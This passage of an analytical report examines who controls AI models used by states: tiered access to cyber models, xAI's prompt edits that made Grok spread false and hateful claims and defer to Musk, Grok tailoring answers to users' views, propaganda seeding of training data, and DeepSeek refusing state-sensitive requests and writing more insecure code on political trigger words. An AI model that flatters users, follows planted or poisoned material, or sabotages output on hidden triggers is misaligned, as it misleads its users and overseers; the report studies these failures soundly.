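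Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use the lowest tier, which is enough to investigate a break-in or confirm a flaw. Running a power station does not by itself qualify a company for the top tier. To rehearse a full attack on its own network, an operator needs an in-house testing team with proof of its skills. Otherwise it has to hire a testing firm, which needs Anthropic's separate approval to work for clients.

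An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for turning an organisation down. Anthropic considers the laws where the organisation operates and the risk that someone could divert the model or force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. The page names no country. The rule about forced access is sensible, but the US government had itself threatened in February to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

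The US government helps review every new applicant for the top tier, even though its defence department had declared Anthropic a security risk only months before. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the page doesn't mention any way to appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

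OpenAI has widened access too. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the less restricted tier of Daybreak. OpenAI says Daybreak as a whole has "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups that had largely missed the first round, such as community banks, local governments, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers.

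By 17 November, NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland were using OpenAI's cyber models, and Ukraine was using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's cyber response team used the models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed, so some attackers had not needed Astra.

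### Should the providers decide?

The providers argue that restriction gives defenders time to repair systems before attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and more than 33,000 of the flaws found by Anthropic and its partners have so far been rated high or critical in severity. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they are large enough to support the argument even if they are quite inaccurate.

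But finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reports that by May the limit was already how fast people could check, report and fix the flaws the models found. A software maker that received 500 serious reports and could fix 20 a week would need 25 weeks, nearly all of a six-month lead. The lead may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected, since by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April score on AISI's 32-step attack.

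Restrictions can also slow down defenders. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a good argument for admitting defenders faster, but a weaker one for releasing the strongest models to everyone, because an attacker with an open-weight model still has a worse tool than Mythos or Astra.

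The main objection is that private companies with their own interests are deciding whose critical systems get protection first. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales for cyber defence a critical source of revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of Anthropic's 11 launch partners, also sell access to Claude through their clouds. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over rivals that had to wait. None of this proves favouritism, since a neutral committee would probably also have started with the makers of the most widely used software. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's choices, because it kept the names of most of the chosen organisations secret.

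The objection is therefore stronger against how the companies chose who got access than against most of the choices that became public. It also gets stronger the longer the restrictions last. In April, Anthropic had found thousands of unrepaired flaws and had good reason to act before anyone could agree on a procedure. By June, about 200 organisations had Mythos, but Anthropic was predicting that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

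Giving the decision to the US government would not obviously be better. In June, US officials shut foreign defenders out of Mythos 5 because of a fault in a different product's safeguards. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the right place for this work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations in any allied country. For now, a European grid operator that wants the top tier of Claude needs approval from Anthropic, a California company that consults the US government, and the operator's own government has no formal say.

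## How xAI changed Grok's answers

A customer with access to a model still depends on the provider not to change how it answers. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the answers of its chatbot Grok several times, sometimes apparently by accident. Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network, so outsiders could see the results, and xAI had to explain some of them.

xAI could change these answers by editing the system prompt, by altering the code that combines the prompt with users' posts and search results, or by training the model again. Of these, only retraining changes the weights.

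### Unprompted answers about South Africa

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt for Grok on X. For several hours, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that one user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern.

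xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had got round the company's review process. It did not say in the statement that Neowin covered who that was. Musk had often promoted similar claims about South Africa, which made people suspect that he was behind the change, but no evidence shows that he ordered it.

Something similar had happened in February. An xAI employee told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and users found the instruction because they could read Grok's prompts. In posts quoted by Fortune (2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin told critics that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the line immediately. Even if xAI's accounts of both incidents are accurate, one employee could change what Grok told everyone on X.

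The May change was easy to notice because it also affected answers to questions that weren't about South Africa. Otherwise, it might have lasted much longer. Tests in April had already shown that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control on xAI's servers. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

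On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives", may have caused this too. But if xAI had already restored the old prompt by then, the cause must have been something else. xAI did not clarify whether the altered prompt and the Holocaust answer were connected.

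xAI promised three remedies, according to IT-Online. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Sixteen hours in July

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was posting praise of Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". By 6 July xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had also given it new instructions to assume that some media information was biased.

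xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it updated code that fed instructions to Grok on X, and the update brought back old instructions that it had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. xAI's engineers tested parts of the instructions separately and traced the posts to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

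Two of those lines could appear in any customer service chatbot's prompt, and someone reviewing the lines one by one might well have approved them. But in a thread full of hateful posts, an instruction to match the tone led Grok to produce more hate.

This explanation is plausible but came late. In its first statement, on 8 July, xAI talked about training and updating the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The next day Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The full account came only on the night of 11 July. xAI seems to have removed the published "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, so it may have thought the line contributed to them.

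xAI's three promises in May had not prevented any of this. The monitoring team did not stop the posts overnight, and xAI says it noticed them on the morning of 8 July. The update stayed live until about 3 p.m., a total of 16 hours. xAI did not call the change unauthorised, so the review process either approved it or did not cover that part of the code. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He urged xAI, which was still publishing its prompts by hand, to publish each one automatically when it went into use.

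### Searches for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Within two days users had noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, looked at 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". In another user's test it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

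AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that Grok 4 also looked up Musk's views when asked about colonising Mars. Users could see where the answer came from only because Grok 4 displayed its searches.

Nobody seems to have instructed Grok 4 to consult Musk's opinions. Willison obtained the system prompt and the instructions for the search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it treated Musk's opinion as relevant when a user asked for its own. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a long comparison of both sides. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison.

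The behaviour therefore came from the trained model and its access to a search engine, but xAI corrected it through the system prompt. The company added a line requiring answers to come "from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison's *xAI* quotes another added line, which told the model not to search the web for its own identity or preferences. These lines instruct the model not to act on the tendency but do not remove it from the weights, so they work only where someone includes them in the prompt.

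xAI's policy of publishing prompts was useful here. It let outsiders see exactly how the company had responded, and a later version of the prompt appears in *Don't Change My View* (2025), an audit of ideological bias in language models. That version lets Grok 4 ignore a user's demand for a particular format on a subjective political question, which would include Willison's demand for one word. But publication cannot reveal what a model learned in training.

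The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X was investigating new racist and hateful posts by Grok. Users had prompted these posts, so the posts do not prove that another employee had changed Grok's instructions, but xAI's safeguards still failed to stop them.

### How far Grok's politics moved

Musk sometimes announced changes in advance. After Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, according to New England Public Media (2025). This is the clearest of the 2025 examples of an owner biasing a model towards his own opinions.

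The New York Times tested whether such fixes had changed Grok's politics more generally. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used xAI's interface for programmers and the system prompts from different dates. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

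One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but blamed the left for more violent incidents when given the 6 July prompt.

Replaying old prompts is a good way to isolate their effect. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that lacked xAI's political instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The prompts therefore probably caused much of the difference. But replaying them cannot show why xAI wrote them or whether Musk approved each one. It also cannot fully recreate what people saw on X, because the published prompt history was incomplete, and it would miss any change xAI made through retraining.

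These edits also did not make Grok reliably conservative. Researchers gave 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The raters considered Grok the most left-wing, one of the researchers wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. A model can move to the right and still seem left-wing to most readers, and the result may also depend on which prompt was in use.

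*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) later found a change in Grok's answers that average scores would not show. Timoneda scripted simulated users who revealed their views on abortion, asked Grok for its own and then pressed it twice for a direct answer. He ran 50 conversations for each kind of user with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (banned in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

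When Grok 3 took a position, its answers roughly matched what users wanted to hear. They averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones, on a scale where 5 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal. Grok 4.3's answers still matched conservative users' views, averaging 3.58 with moderate conservatives and 0.83 with strong ones, but strongly liberal users now got between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the overall average changed little, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3.

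Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended this or it was a side effect of other training. He ran the July conversations through xAI's API, not on X, so the system prompt for X is an unlikely cause. Training is a more likely explanation, though a hidden instruction on xAI's servers could have had the same effect. He kept the Grok 3 conversations, but nobody can repeat them because that model is no longer available.

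### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

On 21 June 2025 Musk proposed going beyond prompt changes and retraining Grok on rewritten data. He wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which he suggested might be called Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then "retrain on that" (post reproduced in LatestLY, 2025). He also asked X users to submit "divisive facts", meaning statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*.

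A model trained on the rewritten text would have no original to compare it with. If the rewriting model deleted a true statement because it looked like an error, the next model might never learn it, and no later change to the system prompt could fully restore it. Musk's complaint that training data contains a lot of garbage is reasonable, and other developers filter their data too. But under his plan, one company's model would have decided what counted as an error in every subject.

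It is unclear whether xAI ever did this. Grok 4 came out 18 days later, but its release does not settle the question, because Musk had suggested that name for the model that would do the rewriting, not the one trained on the result. In a post on 13 July (reproduced in Maginative, 2025), he was still complaining that the internet contained far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense, which suggests that he did not yet consider the problem solved.

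The nearest public product is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, which launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. About nine in ten Republicans had a more conservative biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of Democrats did. On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative biographies, but the relationship was about twice as strong on Grokipedia.

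Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism by comparing 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races without its money. The average shifts were 0.172 and 0.156, a difference small enough to be chance. Their program cannot always distinguish support for a position from a description of it, so some of the slant may not be real. The study still suggests that an owner's general outlook can affect a product without anyone giving his candidates special treatment. It does not examine whether xAI trains Grok on these articles.

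### What a fixed copy would have kept out

The Pentagon hired xAI in the same month as Grok's antisemitic posts, and Pentagon staff now use Grok on GenAI.mil and in Maven. The May edit and the July update affected the service on X. They would not have reached a fixed copy of Grok if the military had run one on its own network in 2025, with its own prompt and code. Even on xAI's own servers, people could still use Grok in its private tab after the company froze the public account in July, according to KION.

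A fixed copy would have been just as sensitive to careless instructions. If an integrator told it to match the tone of the intelligence reports it summarised, and a dozen reports from one source described every truck as hostile, the summary might repeat their alarm without raising any doubt about it. The integrator would be at fault for the instruction, though the weakness it exposed would already have been in the model.

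The searches for Musk's opinion are a harder case because they depended on web access. Without an internet connection, Grok 4 could not have looked up his posts, though it might have retained some of his views from training. With web search, a copy frozen to keep out xAI's mistakes would also have missed the correction xAI made to its own service, and would have kept searching for his opinion until someone installed the new instructions.

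A fixed copy of a model protects a customer only until the customer replaces it. A ministry that moved from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 would have accepted the new political behaviour along with any improvements. Its testers could easily have missed the change if they looked only at the average answer or never varied the user's opinions. This matters outside politics too, because an analyst who already suspects a site needs a model that will not simply agree. Federal rules on the political neutrality of models address only part of the problem, because a model that is neutral on average may still treat individual users differently.

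### One owner for Grok and Starlink

SpaceX now owns both xAI and Starlink. A ship that used Starlink to reach a copy of Grok on SpaceX's computers would depend on one company for both the connection and the answers. Musk showed in 2022, in the waters off Crimea, that he was willing to decide where Starlink would work during a war.

Suppose two unrelated suppliers each had a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their decisions were independent, the chance of losing both services in the same year would be

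0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or once in 400 years on average. If one owner decided for both, the chance could be as high as 5%, or once in 20 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second product from the same owner is a poor backup. The owner could also use a dispute over one service to get better terms for the other. A customer that refused a higher price for Grok might have to worry about its satellite connection, even if nobody made an explicit threat.

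A copy of Grok on the customer's own computers would remove part of this risk, since it would keep running if Starlink went down. The US government has more bargaining power than most customers, because it buys rocket launches from SpaceX and could buy some of them elsewhere. A smaller state that rents Starlink terminals and uses Grok over them has much less.

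## How states shape the text that models learn from

Musk could change Grok's answers because he owned the company that made it. A government can influence models it does not own by publishing text that they train on, or by censoring what its citizens publish. Russia and China are the best-studied cases.

Published text can influence a model's answers in two ways. A developer may include it in the training data, which changes the model's weights. Or a chatbot may find it through a web search while answering a question, and the model then reads the page along with the question, without any change to its weights. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, points out that a provider can block an offending website from searches, but would have to retrain the model to remove what it learned in training. Fine-tuning is cheaper and may suppress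 the unwanted answers, but the underlying tendency may remain.

Researchers often cannot tell how a false claim got into a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot repeats the claim and links to a Russian website, search probably supplied it. If there is no link, the claim may have come from training or from a page the chatbot read but did not cite, or the model may have made it up. Testing chatbots with search switched off would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the two best-known studies tested them as ordinary users get them, mostly with search included.

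### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, therefore suspected that the articles were meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming".

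NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, tested this in early 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard collected 450 answers by putting 15 claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt designed to produce disinformation. The percentages in the full text, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces, correspond to 151 answers that repeated the claim, 217 that refuted it and 82 that did neither. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda articles containing false claims. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots answered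 as if he had, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

Less than seven weeks later, another team got a far lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support a falsehood.

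Much of the gap comes from the questions. NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts to elicit falsehoods, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot that writes a fake news story on request has a safety problem, but the prompt supplies the false claim, so the chatbot might have written the same story if Pravda had never existed.

NewsGuard later gave the German broadcaster DW some unpublished figures. Walter and Muros (2025), in *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?*, report that neutral or leading prompts produced wrong answers in "around 16% of all cases". This could mean 16% of the 300 answers to such prompts or 16% of all 450 answers. If the figures come from the same audit, the malicious prompts account for the rest of the 151 failures:

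- 16% of 300 is 48, which leaves 103 failures in 150 malicious prompts, or 69%.
- 16% of 450 is 72, which leaves 79 failures in 150 malicious prompts, or 53%.

On either reading, the malicious prompts worked more than half the time and raised the overall rate well above what most users would encounter.

The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Timing may also have mattered, because five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and by April a chatbot that searched for the Truth Social story could have found NewsGuard's correction.

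Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that searches return less reliable ones. Three of their questions concerned famous claims, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Copilot produced 28 of the citations and Grok the other six, so how a provider sets up its search seems to matter a great deal.

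Alyukov and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of grooming. This is reasonable for material that chatbots retrieve through web search, though the study was small, in English and done on a single day. It provides little evidence about what the models had learned in training. Data voids and grooming can also occur together, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda copies everything, but this may show only that the network is not selective.

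Intelligence analysts ask about unconfirmed strikes on small towns far more often than ordinary users do, and reliable coverage of such events may not exist yet. A rate of 5% on a mixed set of questions could therefore understate the risk to a military user whose AI model searches the open web.

### Propaganda in the training data

DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up about one page in 50,000. DFRLab still expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Such an effect is plausible for subjects with little other coverage, but DFRLab did not demonstrate it.

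DFRLab then tested what a model had memorised, using the base version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which had not been fine-tuned as a chatbot. Given the opening of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.

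The same test recovered nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. The test could reveal little about Pravda, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. Even a model that can complete an RT article from memory may still call it false when asked, if its training data also included rebuttals.

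The evidence about Chinese state media is much better. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) combines a search of training data, an experiment and tests of commercial models.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public multilingual collection of training text, for documents that shared five-word sequences with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Blocking state media websites would leave much of this text in place, because newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages repeat it. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the repetition continues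 until the phrasing "looks like part of the broader information environment".

Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama-2-13b, a small open-weight model, on state-coordinated news. They then asked the original and the altered model the same questions about Chinese politics and compared the answers. If the extra training had made no difference, each model should have given the more pro-government answer about half the time. After only 6,400 documents, the altered model did so nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect, so the language alone does not explain the change. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

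The experiment shows that state text can change a model, but not how much it has changed commercial models. The altered model was trained on the 6,400 documents last and in concentrated form. A commercial developer mixes such documents with a vast amount of other text and then fine-tunes the model, which might weaken the documents' effect.

The researchers also tested commercial models by asking the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. In a blinded comparison, nine people judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, with little difference where it was free. When one of the researchers repeated the core tests on newer models in 2026, every model was still more favourable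 to China in Chinese.

The comparison of countries shows only a correlation. People who live under censorship may also write more cautiously on their own websites, and a model would learn from that caution. This would still be an effect of state control, but filtering out state media would not remove it.

China's government has long scripted news for its own citizens, and this news has left a measurable trace in AI models. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect this is a by-product of ordinary training, not deliberate manipulation. They warn that governments may now start to influence models on purpose. Many analysts believe the Pravda network was built to do this, but there is so far no comparable proof that it has left such a trace.

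Developers can filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to remove Russian state propaganda by blocking websites and filtering Russian-language pages by topic. They filtered by topic because Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so pages on those subjects mostly repeat the official view. Such filtering has a drawback for an intelligence agency, since a model trained without Russian propaganda may be worse at recognising it. It also gives developers some of the control over the historical record that Musk wanted for Grok, though they delete pages rather than rewrite them.

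*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents an open collection of 118 million state media articles, which should make it easier to find state text in languages other than Chinese. Developers could compare the collection with their own training data, much as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese.

### DeepSeek's limits outside China

A state can also regulate the companies that train models. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has to follow such rules at home, but anyone in the world can download its open-weight models.

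In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers that echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). On one set of sensitive questions, DeepSeek V3.1 gave such answers 5% of the time in English and 12% of the time in Chinese (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

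CAISI was not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of whether Chinese models follow state narratives, and the resulting report described them as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. But the gap between DeepSeek's English and Chinese answers is probably real, because it fits what Waight and colleagues found in models from several companies.

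CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases, and did so more often when the system prompt mentioned something politically sensitive in China. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of politically sensitive words and ran each pairing five times, for 30,250 tests in total (TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*). CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has something to gain from worries about insecure code.

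News reports said the sensitive words made insecure code up to 50% more likely, which is a relative increase. In the most prominent example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is about 1.4 times the normal rate, or eight more flawed programs in every hundred. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspects that CrowdStrike chose an especially bad case, because it gave this figure for one very specific scenario and readers cannot tell how the model did when prompts mentioned Taiwan or Hong Kong.

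Nobody has established the cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have caused emergent misalignment, in which training one behaviour unexpectedly changes others. The model may have come to associate words such as "Uyghur" with something bad, and then written worse code whenever they appeared. That is plausible, but testing the model's outputs cannot distinguish such an accident from a trigger planted on purpose.

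### Running such a model offline

A government that does not want to depend on American providers might download DeepSeek's weights and run them on an isolated network. DeepSeek could not access that copy, and any filters on the company's own servers would not apply to it, but the model would still have the limits it learned in training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found good evidence that some of a state's political limits carry over into the models developed there. They gave the models requests that were identical except for the country, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese-developed models, even the open-weight ones, refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the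 aim was a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censors were similarly more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

Liu and colleagues cannot say whether regulation, training data or some other choice by the developers caused the refusals, and their tests could not fully separate limits in the weights from limits in the surrounding software. Whatever the cause, an agency's analyst who asked how protests might spread through a Chinese city could get a refusal, while a colleague who asked the same about Paris got a full answer. If the analyst asked in Chinese, the model would be more likely to change the subject than to refuse, which is easier to miss. Rewording the request might help, since the models that refused most often were not the ones whose refusals were hardest to get around.

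Even on a sealed network, the hypothetical report assistant may still retrieve a Pravda story if the internal archive it searches includes articles collected from the open web. It may then summarise the story as it would any other report. The integrator can remove the article, but only after somebody notices it.

An agency can test for political limits by changing only the country or the language of a request and comparing the answers. Insecure code is harder to test for because the effect appears only "in the long-term average", according to CrowdStrike (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flawed programs from 19% to 27% as statistically significant, an agency would need about 430 programs requested with the sensitive words and 430 without them, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. It would also have to guess which words trigger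 the effect. Checking all code for flaws before use would be more practical, and the agency should do that anyway, since 19% of programs were flawed even without the sensitive words.

Choosing a model by its country of origin would not solve the problem. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested how open-weight models adapted for post-Soviet languages respond to Russian disinformation. It found that the training text, the languages it covers and the format of the prompt matter more than whether a model was made for Ukrainian or Russian users. This contradicts the common assumption that models made for Ukrainian users will resist Russian narratives and those made for Russian users will repeat them. A ministry that bans DeepSeek and then questions an American model in Chinese may still get an answer shaped partly by Chinese state media.

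## The firms and engineers who prepare training data

State propaganda can change a model only if it gets past the people who prepare the model's training data. They choose the examples, write the rules for labelling them and decide what to throw away. Some work for the model provider and others for data firms the provider hires.

### How people prepare training data

Suppose an army wants a program that identifies vehicles in drone video of a road. Someone first has to choose where to film and which kinds of vehicle to label. *Behind the Scenes*, by the satellite company Maxar, describes this step for a public set of satellite images of roads. The project's partners looked for areas that existing data did not cover, and 15 people labelled the images. Maxar recommends labelling only three to five features at a time to avoid overloading the labellers. That is sensible, but leaving out a category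 can cause errors. If the army's list has "tank", "truck" and "car" but no "ambulance", labellers will probably mark ambulances as trucks, and the program will never report an ambulance.

Someone then writes the labelling instructions, which must cover doubtful cases, such as a vehicle half hidden by a tree or a dark shape that might be a shadow. The first version is often poor. When Google hired outside labellers for Project Maven in 2017, its engineers developed better guidelines over the following month, according to The Intercept (2019).

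Preparing speech data also requires rules. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) quotes a former manager at Appen, an Australian data company, who had to standardise the spelling of Somali. The language has several dialects, and the only dictionary his team could find was Italian to Somali. If two dialects pronounce a name differently, whether a later search finds both versions depends on the spelling rule.

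Labellers also disagree with each other. Labelbox, which sells labelling software, describes two common checks. One is to have several people label the same item and measure how often they agree. The other is to compare each person's labels with a "gold standard", a set of items whose answers the project's managers have already fixed. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right

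0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of the time. But labellers who follow the same instructions do not make their mistakes independently. If the instructions are wrong about shadows, all three may agree on the wrong answer. The vote also hides doubt, because the training data usually records "truck" whether the labellers voted three to none or two to one.

Data engineers, who write the software that collects and sorts training data, then filter that data. The developers who removed Russian propaganda by topic were doing this. In the army's case, an engineer might delete blurred frames to improve quality and so leave the program with few examples of dust storms to learn from.

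Engineers may also add synthetic data, or computer-generated examples. If only 30 photographs of a new rocket launcher exist, they can render 10,000 pictures of it from different angles. But if none of those pictures shows the launcher under a camouflage net, the program may fail to recognise it in the field. For language models, another model often writes the synthetic examples, and its mistakes can pass to the new model. Musk's plan to rewrite all human knowledge with Grok would have been an extreme case of this.

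The officer using the program sees a box on a screen labeled "truck", perhaps with a percentage, but not the list of categories, the rule for shadows, the split votes or the deleted frames. The office that buys the program can ask for these only if it knows they exist.

### A labelling error that testing would miss

A second invented example shows how much one rule can matter. A camera films the road to a military checkpoint, and a model estimates the probability that an approaching vehicle is a threat. Soldiers get an alert when the estimate is 35% or above. For pickup trucks arriving after dark, the true probability of a threat, p, is 0.20.

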